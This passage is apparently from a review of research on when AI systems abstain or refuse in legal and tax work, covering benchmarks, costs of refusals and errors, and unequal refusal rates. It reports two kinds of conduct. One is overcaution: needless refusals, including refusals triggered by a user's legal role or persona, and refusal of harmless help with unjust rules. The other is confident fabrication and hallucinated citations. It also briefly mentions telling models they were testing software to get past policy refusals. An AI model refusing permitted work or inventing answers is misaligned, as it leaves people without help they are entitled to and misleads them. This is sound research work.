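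Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the ratio *k* for legal research and offers 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations. This is a serious gap, because a law firm cannot choose a policy, or decide whether to buy the gate, from the error rates alone. Records of sanctions, lawyers' hourly rates and review times could help estimate the ratio, but it would still differ between a firm's appeal brief and a first motion by someone without a lawyer. Demir would leave the choice to the lawyer or firm using the tool.

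The scoring also assumes that someone is available to review the items. For the tenant in Jacksonville, an item sent for review is a refusal unless a legal aid office reviews it. In the earlier example, the invented costs put *k* at 10 for people who can pay a lawyer and 2 for those who would do nothing. At 2, the gate still beats Gemini alone, by 32 to 40.

The rate of wrong citations also depends on how often the right holding is missing, which Demir set at 31 percent. If it were missing only 5 percent of the time, Gemini alone would pick a wrong holding in about 11 percent of items instead of 19 percent. The test also does not cover other ways a real authority can fail, such as when a later court has overruled the case or the case comes from another state.

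### Documents that do not contain the answer

Many legal AI tools search a database and then write an answer from the documents they find, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Such a tool should abstain when the search misses the passage it needs. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called LegalRewardBench. It starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each paired with the passage that answers it.

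For each question, the researchers assembled sets of ten passages. Some sets had the needed passage and nine distractors. The others had ten distractors and excluded everything on the needed passage's topic, so that no neighbouring passage could give the answer away. The researchers chose distractors at random, by matching keywords, or by similarity of meaning. Four open models then answered each question using each of its sets.

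When the needed passage was missing and the distractors were random, the models correctly declined 95 percent of the time. They declined 74 percent of the time when the distractors were chosen by keyword or by meaning. The lower figure is more realistic because a working search engine returns passages that resemble the question. The models also declined too often when they had the needed passage. They attempted an answer 81 percent of the time when given only that passage, and 70 to 75 percent of the time when similar-looking distractors were added.

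*Beyond Case Law* found weaker results on questions about statutes. When the supplied text was insufficient, the only correct response was to abstain. HyperClovaX-14B, one of the models in the study, abstained in only 43 percent of these cases and confidently made up answers in the rest.

Franzone and colleagues wanted to train better *reward models*, which score other models' replies so that developers can train those models to give higher-scoring ones. If a reward model scores a fluent invention above an honest refusal, the models trained on its scores will learn to invent answers. The researchers made 1,220 pairs of replies, each with one better reply, and measured how often a model scored that reply higher. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Ministral-8B, a small open model, was right 59.3 percent of the time before training and 84.9 percent after the best version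 of the training.

Training on the original legal pairs had raised the score by less than three points because the paired replies differed so much in length. A correct refusal averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the unsupported answer beside it about 104, so a model could learn to judge replies by their length. Most of the improvement came after the researchers rewrote replies to make the lengths more similar. The trained model also rose from 54 to 70 percent on yes-or-no questions about US housing law. Before training, it had answered "yes" to almost all of them.

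The final test set is small, however. It has 156 pairs, and refusing is the right response in only 47 of them. The researchers divided the data by question, so those pairs come from only about ten questions. The 84.9 percent figure combines the test set with a validation set of similar size, but together they cover only about 20 questions on one area of law. The researchers also used the same prompts to rewrite the training and test replies, so the model may have learned to recognize the style of the rewrites. They did not check whether a chatbot trained with the improved reward model would refuse at better times.

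### Commercial research tools

When marketing its legal assistant, Casetext promised to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested whether products sold to lawyers lived up to such claims. In spring 2024, they put 202 open-ended questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. They graded the replies by hand.

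They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. A reply was "incomplete" if the tool refused, gave irrelevant information, or answered correctly without citing anything. The last column here divides the hallucinations by all the replies that were not incomplete:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete replies |
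|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

A product can lower its error count by answering less, as the two Thomson Reuters tools show. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on half as many questions as Westlaw's tool, but it also gave half as many complete answers, and those were wrong about as often as Westlaw's. This matches a flat risk–coverage curve, on which users get fewer answers but not more reliable ones. Lexis+ AI did better than both because it was more accurate, and it had the fewest incomplete replies.

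Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's 62 percent figure to its library, which held articles by the company's own lawyers but not the cases and statutes themselves. A cautious threshold for answering is therefore probably not the cause. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could look elsewhere. The 62 percent also includes correct answers without citations, so the true refusal rate is lower by an unknown amount.

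The researchers also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but left in the sentences that relied on them. If so, it removed the information that would have helped a lawyer catch the error.

These products have had more than two years to change, so the 2024 figures may not reflect their current error rates. But the problem persists. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool and filing them without checking them.

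### Reasoning and newer models

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The tests used 20 general datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. On average, the reasoning models abstained on 24 percent fewer of the questions that called for it, including in mathematics and science, where such models are usually strongest.

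Letting one of these models reason for longer generally made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final reply was definite. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding verifiably correct answers in training pushes models to give definite replies even when a question has no definite answer. Instructions on when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention.

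Newer training methods have appeared since that study. One follow-up, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), states its finding in its title. This suggests that the damage comes from how developers reward reasoning, not from reasoning itself. *EARS* (2026) describes another method, Abstain-R1, which trains a model to abstain when a request lacks information and to ask for what is missing. That would suit the tenant who forgets to mention Florida. *Twin Worlds* (2026) still says that even large models often fail to abstain, but it bases this on Kirichenko's study and on Kalai's tests of leading models from late 2025.

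Evidence on the strongest current models in law is limited. Most of the generative models Demir tested are cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best ones, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none. Franzone and colleagues used open models. Stronger models may well know more law and search better, which would leave them with fewer questions to decline, but they would not necessarily recognize the ones that remain. Demir cites a 2026 study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall.

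### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Demir's format suits checking whether a case supports a sentence, where the possible answers are known in advance. It is less informative about how models handle requests for advice, because a tenant's question doesn't come with a "none of these" option to remind the model that it can decline. In a 2025 study that Demir cites, researchers asked models to write legal arguments and told them to stop if the facts gave no basis for one. Most of the models wrote an argument anyway.

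In an open-ended reply, an AI system can also decline part of a question and answer the rest, so researchers have to decide what counts as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues include replies that express uncertainty or answer only in part. Franzone and colleagues count any reply that reaches a legal conclusion as an attempted answer, even with caveats. If a chatbot told the tenant that her notice was probably flawed but that it couldn't be sure, Kirichenko and colleagues could count the reply as an abstention, while Franzone and colleagues would count it as an answer. The two studies' abstention rates therefore can't be compared directly.

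Longer replies give a system more chances to be wrong. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and Magesh and colleagues think this partly explains Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. A single confidence figure for a reply that long is little help in identifying which sentence to doubt. Grading such replies is also slow, because someone with legal training has to read the sources. Even then, two graders agreed on only 85 percent of a sample. The slow grading helps explain why the study had 202 questions, compared with 5,314 in Demir's.

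Even careful grading of open-ended answers can miss the error that matters most to the tenant. Magesh and colleagues graded a reply as correct if everything in it was true and relevant, even if it did not fully address the question. A reply could therefore pass if it accurately explained her defense and cited the right statute but never mentioned the rent deposit. Franzone and colleagues do check whether a reply leaves out an essential condition, but that check decided only 38 of their 1,220 pairs, and only two of those are in the test set.

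## What refusals and errors cost when AI prepares tax returns

Demir had no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong legal answer is than a needless review. Such an estimate is easier to make for tax, because the right answer is a sum of money and the law sets penalties for errors. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) estimate the dollar cost of both errors and refusals by AI systems that calculate people's tax. Refusing everyone would cost $270 per return. The best system cost $15.78 per return, mostly because of the 5% of returns it refused.

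### The test cases and the double check

The researchers used 100 cases from SARA, a test of US federal tax law. Each case describes an invented household in a few sentences and asks how much tax someone owes. In one case from Sadowski and Chudziak's *Solving Versus Verifying* (2026), Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her spouse Bob had no income, and they filed separately. The correct answer is $6,621.

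A model could work out the tax directly from the statutes and the household's facts, or it could translate both into a *logic program*, a set of facts and if–then rules written in the programming language Prolog. Ordinary software then ran the program to compute the tax. A taxpayer or auditor can inspect such a program line by line. In a third version, people had already translated the statutes by hand, and the model translated only the household's facts, using similar worked cases as a guide. If the program didn't run, the system gave no answer, and the researchers counted that as a refusal.

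They also tested a double check, which resembles Demir's agreement gate but uses a single model. The system attempts the case twice, by the same method or two different ones, and defers to a tax professional if the results disagree.

### Pricing an error and a refusal

Jurayj and colleagues assigned each outcome a cost:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overpayment.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the true amount, whichever is larger, the cost is 20 percent of the shortfall. This is the federal penalty for a "substantial understatement".
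- If it refuses, the cost is $270.
- A correct answer or a smaller underpayment costs nothing.

If a household owes $20,000 and the system reports $21,000, the error costs $1,000. If the system reports $14,000, the penalty is $1,200. If it reports $16,000, the cost is zero, because the $4,000 shortfall is under the limit for a penalty.

The average over all 100 cases is the system's *break-even price*. This is the lowest fixed fee a company could charge for preparing returns without losing money, if it compensated customers for its errors and paid a professional to handle whatever its system refused. The calculation leaves out computing, which cost less than $1 per question. This company loses $270 on a refusal, compared with $1 for the provider in the earlier example, so it has far less reason to refuse.

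The formula is too lenient on underpayments, though. If a system reported zero tax for everyone who owed $5,000 or less, the formula would assign no cost to those returns. The same federal penalty can also apply to negligence, but the researchers had to assume that relying on an AI system is not negligent in itself. The error costs that follow are therefore probably too low.

### When the double check is worth it

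When DeepSeek-R1 answered directly, it got 74 cases right and 26 wrong, and the wrong answers cost $1,170 each on average. Its break-even price was $304.29, so its users would have been better off if it had refused every return. The double check brought the break-even price down to $94.20.

For better systems, the double check often raised the price. It rose from $47.43 to $77.51 for OpenAI's o3 writing its own logic programs, and from $15.78 to $29.28 for GPT-5 working with the hand-translated statutes. The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to the double check, but its results table lists it under the single attempt. The table must be right, since the double check refused ten returns, which alone add $27 to the price.

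Splitting each price into refusals and errors explains the difference. A refusal rate of 5 percent adds 5 percent of $270, or $13.50, and errors account for the rest. In this table, each cell gives the single attempt first and the double check after the arrow:

| System | Refusals per 100 | Cost of errors per return | Break-even price | Double check pays if a refusal costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
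| GPT-5, hand-translated statutes | 5 → 10 | $2.28 → $2.28 | $15.78 → $29.28 | Never pays |
| o3, its own logic programs | 10 → 26 | $20.43 → $7.31 | $47.43 → $77.51 | $82 |
| o3, hand-translated statutes | 6 → 18 | $44.06 → $9.53 | $60.26 → $58.13 | $288 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-translated statutes | 5 → 14 | $234.49 → $2.28 | $247.99 → $40.08 | $2,580 |

The last column shows the saving on errors divided by the increase in refusals. When o3 writes its own programs, the double check saves $13.12 in errors per return and adds 16 refusals per 100 returns. This is a saving of $82 for each extra refusal, so the check saves money overall only if a refusal costs the user less than about $82. Chow's rule uses the same comparison, but for a single answer instead of a batch of returns. For DeepSeek-R1 the cutoff is above $880, because a price of $94.20 allows at most 34 refusals.

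GPT-5's double check removed three of its nine errors but saved no money, presumably because those three were small underpayments, which the formula counts as costing nothing. GPT-4.1 made eight errors in a single attempt, one fewer than GPT-5, but they cost about a hundred times as much. Three of them accounted for nearly all of that cost, and the double check caught them. A buyer who looked only at error rates would have misjudged both systems.

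A system can also be expensive without making any errors. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same answer both directly and through a logic program, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, and refused the other 53. That put its break-even price at $143.10, about nine times that of GPT-5's single attempt.

With only 100 cases, a few large mistakes can swing the result. The paper gives GPT-4.1's $247.99 a margin of plus or minus $341.76. GPT-5's two prices have margins of about $10 and $14, so their ranges overlap. The $82 cutoff is just as uncertain and could change substantially with a different hundred households.

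### Whose refusal costs $270?

When the Treasury Department announced a free government filing service, it wrote that the average American spends "$270 and 13 hours" on filing taxes. Jurayj and colleagues use the $270 to represent the personal or professional time that a return takes, but the Treasury lists the 13 hours in addition to the $270.

The IRS (2024), the federal tax agency, later estimated the average cost of filing a return at $290 in expenses, or $560 including the value of the taxpayer's time. People with no business income spend $160, and people with business income spend $620. For the lowest fifth by income, the average is $80. The next year's figures, in the National Taxpayers Union's *Individual Income Tax Compliance Burdens Ease for the New Filing Season*, are almost the same.

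Putting these amounts into the formula in place of $270 gives a different answer for each group. This is the result for o3 with its own logic programs, keeping the cost of errors fixed:

| Cost of a refusal | Single attempt | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| $80 (lowest fifth by income) | $28.43 | $28.11 |
| $160 (no business income) | $36.43 | $48.91 |
| $270 (the paper's average) | $47.43 | $77.51 |
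| $620 (business income) | $82.43 | $168.51 |

The double check makes almost no difference to the poorest filers but doubles the cost for people with businesses. Errors on business returns are probably larger too, which would make the check more useful to these filers, but SARA's short cases can't show how much larger those errors are.

If GPT-5 refuses and errs at the same rates for everyone, a company charging everyone $15.78 would need $33.28 to cover a business filer but only $10.28 to cover someone without a business. It would lose money on every business filer and cover the loss with fees from people with simpler returns.

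Refusing to help poor people can cost them more than the $80 figure, which covers only what people spent on returns they filed. The IRS says its estimates exclude psychological costs and losses from poor choices about deductions and credits. Programs such as the Earned Income Tax Credit pay low-income workers through the tax system, and the U.S. Digital Service's *Filing taxes for free with IRS’ Direct File* reports that one in five eligible taxpayers don't claim the credits they are due. Someone who gives up after a refusal may spend nothing on filing and lose an entire credit. If that credit were worth $1,000, people who would give up if refused would lose an average of about $120 with o3's single attempt and about $267 with the double check.

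The formula leaves out returns that nobody files. It also leaves out audits, delay and stress, some of which follow errors and some refusals, so it isn't clear whether errors or refusals would do more harm if everything were counted. Jurayj and colleagues warn against treating their results as advice to individual taxpayers, and say that questions of liability and the effects on vulnerable people should be settled before anyone deploys such a system.

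### Familiar cases and harder returns

SARA has been public since 2020, and models may have seen its cases in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested this by asking models to pick the original wording of a case from a set that included close paraphrases. After a correction for chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90 percent and the older GPT-4o about 25 percent.

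The researchers then changed the amounts in the cases and the numbers in the tax rules. GPT-5's direct answers fell from 80 to 74 percent correct, while its logic programs, run against hand-translated statutes, rose from 83 to 89 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70 to 54 percent when answering directly but held steady with logic programs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by about the same amount with both methods. Still, the prices for direct answers are more likely to be too low for new taxpayers.

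Averages over SARA also mix easy households with hard ones. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) selected 35 of the hardest numerical cases and had models write the whole logic program, including the rules. The best result, from o3, was 44.4 percent correct. Across the benchmark, logic programs led to more refusals and direct answers to more errors, so the choice of method also affects who bears the cost. The taxpayer has to look elsewhere for an answer when a program fails to run, whereas a wrong direct answer may go into the return.

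An actual return has many more lines than a SARA question. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models in the summer of 2025 on 51 fairly simple federal returns, with all the necessary information provided. The best model got every checked line right on 32 percent of the returns, or 52 percent when each line could be off by up to $5. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789 from the tax brackets, but the official table gives $2,792. The IRS expects the exact figure, while the cost formula assigns no cost to a $3 underpayment.

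Models in that test also sometimes refused, on policy grounds, to prepare what looked like a real person's return, so the researchers told the models they were helping to test tax software. A real taxpayer can't truthfully say that, and would face refusals unrelated to the model's confidence in its answer.

Newer models do much better. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* uses 55 invented returns for tax year 2025 and withholds some facts, which the AI system can get only by asking a simulated taxpayer. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome on 81.8 percent of the returns. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64.0 percent, the highest score on that measure. These results can't be converted into break-even prices because they don't measure how many dollars each wrong return was off by.

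### When the taxpayer's facts conflict

The prices so far are for cases where the taxpayer has described the situation correctly. To test what happens otherwise, Sadowski and Chudziak used 91 SARA cases to make 78 versions with a necessary number missing and 108 with a contradiction. In one contradictory version, Alice and Bob file jointly in one sentence and separately in another. Six models had to return either a dollar amount or "null", meaning that the facts don't determine an answer.

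When a number was missing, the models abstained in 27 to 92 percent of cases. Qwen3.7-Plus abstained least often and often answered $0 instead. Contradictions were much harder for the models. The four that were accurate on the unaltered cases abstained on at most 15 percent of the contradictory ones, and usually gave the same figure they would have given without the conflicting sentence. For Alice, GPT-5 mini again returned $6,621.

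The researchers then put a different task to the same models. In a separate call, the model sees the same statute, facts and question, but it doesn't calculate anything. It only labels the input as sound, missing a fact or contradictory. If the label is "contradictory", the software discards the answer and abstains. This *contradiction gate* adds one call per case and needs no training:

| Model | Abstained on contradictory cases | With the gate | Accuracy lost on unaltered cases |
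|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0 |

The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are less impressive than they look because the two models had few correct answers to lose. They got only 30 and 18 percent of the unaltered cases right, perhaps because the response format left them no room to work through the arithmetic. Answers also counted as right if they were within 10 percent of the true tax. On Alice's return, a 10 percent overstatement would cost $662, more than twice the cost of a refusal.

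Solving the same case again was a poor substitute for the gate. When Sadowski and Chudziak compared three attempts by each model, the attempts disagreed on only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictory cases. The double check that helped DeepSeek-R1 would probably miss most of these contradictions, since both attempts can overlook the same sentence. The comparison slightly disadvantages repeated solving, however, because four of the models ran at a setting that minimizes variation in their answers.

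The gate ignores the "missing a fact" label because refusing on that basis would turn away too many taxpayers whose cases have a definite answer. The models applied the label to 80 percent of the unaltered cases, often because the description omitted something like the taxpayer's age or itemized deductions. A strict reader could fairly ask for those details, but if each refusal costs $270, refusing all of these cases would cost an average of $216 per return.

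Even the narrower gate can be expensive. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged a contradiction in 5.5 percent of the unaltered cases. At $270 each, those refusals would add about $15 per return, nearly as much as GPT-5's break-even price. If one real return in 20 contained a contradiction, the gate would save money only if a missed contradiction cost more than about $640 on average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrongly flagged none of the unaltered cases, the gate saves money whenever a missed contradiction costs more than a refusal.

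Detection also depended on the kind of conflict. The four accurate models caught at least 94 percent of the conflicts over filing status, but only 30 to 59 percent of those over dependents. Some of those misses may be correct readings of the law. A household can have a child but no dependents, because a child counts as one only if they meet tests such as age and financial support. Alice's conflict is simpler, and resolving it shouldn't cost anyone $270, because she knows whether she and Bob filed jointly.

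## Which users and which questions are refused most

The break-even prices for tax returns are based on the assumption that a system refuses and errs at the same rates for everyone, which is unlikely. A system with a confidence threshold refuses more often for any group whose questions tend to get low confidence scores, and some language models have refused more often because of a job title or a short personal description. Most of this evidence comes from outside law, and no published study seems to have measured refusals by income.

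### One threshold, two groups

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a legal AI system one question. Its training data contained many cases like those of group A and few like those of group B. It answers whenever its confidence is at least 0.90. These figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 |
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 85% | 70% |
| Questions above the threshold | 600 | 60 |
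| Coverage | 75% | 30% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 95% | 70% |
| False abstentions | 110 | 98 |

The threshold raises accuracy across both groups from 82 to 93 percent, which the provider can call a success, but group B's answers are no more accurate than before, and its members now get answers to only 30 percent of their questions. The accuracy gap between the groups grows from 15 to 25 points. Almost half of group B's questions end in a false abstention, compared with 14 percent of group A's.

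Group B has low coverage because its questions get low confidence scores. Its accuracy stays at 70 percent because those scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Better scores would not necessarily raise its coverage. If confident answers were right 95 percent of the time in both groups, the accuracy gap would disappear, but the system would still refuse 70 percent of group B's questions.

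With the invented costs used earlier, the threshold lowers the average loss for people who can pay a lawyer after a refusal, from $450 to about $188 in group A and from $900 to $480 in group B. For people who would do nothing after a refusal, it raises the average loss by about $38 in group A and $420 in group B.

### When abstaining lowers accuracy

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real models. They used five datasets in which a misleading clue gives the right answer for most examples but not for all. The last column shows what happened to the group with the lowest accuracy as the model abstained more:

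| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | Hair color | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (photos) | Water bird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | A support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

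Average accuracy rose on all five. In the X-ray data, doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Even where abstaining helped the worst group, it helped others more. On MultiNLI, when the model answered half the questions instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next worst. Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group, and found that the worst group would have done substantially better under it.

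They then proved a condition under which abstaining makes a group's answers steadily less accurate. Give each prediction a *margin*, which equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here starts at 0 for a pure guess and has no upper limit. At a threshold τ, the model answers only when the margin is at least τ (a right answer) or at most −τ (a wrong one). If *F*(*x*) is the share of margins at or below *x*, accuracy on the answered questions is:

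*A*(τ) = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ))

The proof covers margins that are spread symmetrically around their mean and are left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of *F* curves downward everywhere below the mean. A bell curve meets both conditions. For a group with such margins, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if the model gets at least half of the group's questions right when it answers everything, and steadily worsens it otherwise.

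For example, if a bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5, the model is right 69 percent of the time with no abstentions and 82 percent of the time when it abstains below a confidence threshold of 1. If the mean is −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31 to 18 percent.

A model that gets more than half of a group's questions right may still become less accurate for that group as it abstains more. In the Waterbirds and X-ray data, accuracy for the worst groups started above half, then rose and fell as the model abstained more. The proof didn't apply to these groups because their margins were lopsided.

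Jones and colleagues tested making accuracy more equal across groups before adding a threshold. They retrained the models with group DRO, a method that minimizes error on whichever group the model serves worst. Abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at close to the rate of the imaginary model. But the method needs a group label on every training example, and a legal AI company may not know who asked which question. The paper also leaves the cost of abstaining and the fairness of unequal coverage to later work.

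### Reliability gaps in court data

The remedy is less reliable on legal text. In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, Santosh and Chowdhury (2025) trained models to classify cases from the European Court of Human Rights and from the highest courts of the United States, Switzerland and China. For each group of cases, they paired every correct prediction with every incorrect one and measured how often the model was more confident in the incorrect one. A perfect confidence score would give 0 percent and a random one 50 percent.

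In the human rights cases, the figure was 26 percent for the youngest applicants, 9 percent for the middle age group and 21 percent for the oldest. The middle group supplied 68 percent of the training cases. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because in the Swiss cases the figure was 33 percent for public law and 18 percent for civil law, although public law had more training cases. Italian-language cases made up 5 percent of the Swiss training data, yet the model ranked its predictions better on them than on the German or French ones.

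Santosh and Chowdhury tried several methods of reducing bias, including group DRO. These often narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups while widening the gap in reliability. Group DRO narrowed both gaps between the Swiss language groups, but no method narrowed the reliability gap between areas of Swiss law. Training the models on legal documents first was more dependable, generally improving both accuracy and reliability and often narrowing the gaps as well.

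Some of the paper's conclusions rest on a second measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which may partly reflect group size. In the Chinese data, this area was about 12 times as high for men as for women, although the model was about equally accurate for both. Men made up 92 percent of the training cases. The paper shows where a threshold would work badly, but it gives no refusal rates by group, so readers cannot tell which users would be refused most.

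The harm from a refusal depends on whether someone else will then decide the case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical bank whose AI system predicts whether loan applicants will repay. It compares two ways to handle an uncertain prediction. In *selective abstention*, the system hides the prediction from the loan officer, who decides alone. In *selective friction*, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag.

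Predictions are likely to be more uncertain for applicants from groups with thin credit histories. Under selective abstention, which withholds uncertain predictions, officers would more often review these applicants unaided, which takes longer and varies from one officer to the next. Selective friction instead shows the officer the prediction with a warning about its uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues argue that both designs risk unlawful discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, but that selective friction is easier to justify because the officer still sees the prediction. They concede that it may not improve decisions, because people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and many have trouble interpreting uncertainty warnings.

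Under either design, the applicant still gets a decision. The tenant in Jacksonville is using a chatbot with no officer to take over, so she gets no answer if it withholds an uncertain one.

### Refusals set off by a legal role

Language models also refuse for policy reasons unrelated to confidence, and legal work can trigger these refusals. Lawyers and courts that can't send confidential files to an outside company may run a small model on their own computers. Prompting guides often advise users to begin by stating their role. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of following this advice in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*.

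They took 1,652 paragraphs from the facts of 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and asked four small models to extract the key information, in three languages. They ran each request with and without an opening sentence in which the user claims to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. Each cell shows the refusal rate without that sentence and then with it:

| Model | English | German | French |
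|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% → 69.0% | 25.6% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% |

Llama handled at least half of the English paragraphs without the opening sentence but refused the same paragraphs with it, so lack of ability can't explain its English result. A court that switched to Gemma or Qwen would hardly see the problem, so the choice of model matters more here than the wording.

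German speakers can still face this effect, despite the small rise in German. Kucherenko and colleagues also used harmless prompts on sensitive topics such as violence and sex, and Llama's average refusal rate on these in German rose from 16 to 52 percent when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. In English, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after an instruction to ignore their content restrictions.

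A lawyer who notices the pattern can delete the sentence and try again. The study doesn't cover people without lawyers, who are unlikely to claim to work for a supreme court. Nobody seems to have tested whether saying "I am representing myself" has a similar effect.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short personal description before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One described a neuroscientist from Boston. Another was in the voice of Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and speaks imperfect English. These are the shares of questions that each model refused:

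| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, well educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, well educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Being foreign or having little schooling did not much change Claude's refusal rate on its own, but the two together tripled it. The other two models showed no similar increase.

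In many of the extra refusals, Claude withheld answers that it gave to other users. Sometimes it declined to discuss subjects such as weapons, drugs or female anatomy. At other times it presented the refusal as uncertainty, telling one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". That reads like an abstention, but the user's description caused it, since the question was the same. Claude answered 69 percent of the science questions correctly when the user was described as a less educated Iranian, compared with 96 percent when it had no description.

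Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their stereotyped descriptions may exaggerate the effect, and few people introduce themselves this way. None of the questions was about law. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct retest on current ones.

Studies of newer models suggest that outright refusals have become rarer on ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions in nine languages to four models. GPT-4o refused 1.5 percent of the Swahili questions and 2 percent of the Zulu ones, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found fewer needless refusals in newer model families, except in Gemma, where they increased. Telling a model to adopt a persona of a certain race, gender or religion changed the refusal rate, but less than the choice of model or task did.

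Models do not always refuse the less privileged group more often. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity. One small model in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) refused 17 percent of tweets in Standard English and 12 percent of those in African American English.

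The subject of a question may matter as much as who asks it. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that naming a demographic group can alone make a model refuse a harmless prompt. Its audit did not include legal questions, but the same effect could affect discrimination claims, since someone rejected by a landlord because of her religion can hardly ask about it without mentioning religion.

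Even when a model doesn't refuse, its answer can change with the user, and a comparison of refusal rates would miss any resulting harm. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real people's chatbot conversations before identical questions about law and government benefits. The two open models they tested were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit, even though the question contained all the relevant facts and gender did not affect eligibility.

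### Requests to get around a rule

Some people with legal problems ask how to get around a rule they think is unfair. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models, including the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 families, on 1,290 such requests built using an AI system. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, such as governments, employers, creditors and landlords. Most were either rules a reasonable person would immediately consider unjust, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families, or rules with a compelling reason for an exception. The rest were sound rules, included for comparison.

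The models declined to help with 75.4 percent of the requests about rules that did not deserve compliance. When the requests involved no independently dangerous information, they still declined 59.6 percent. In more than half of these refusals, the models discussed why the rule was indefensible before declining.

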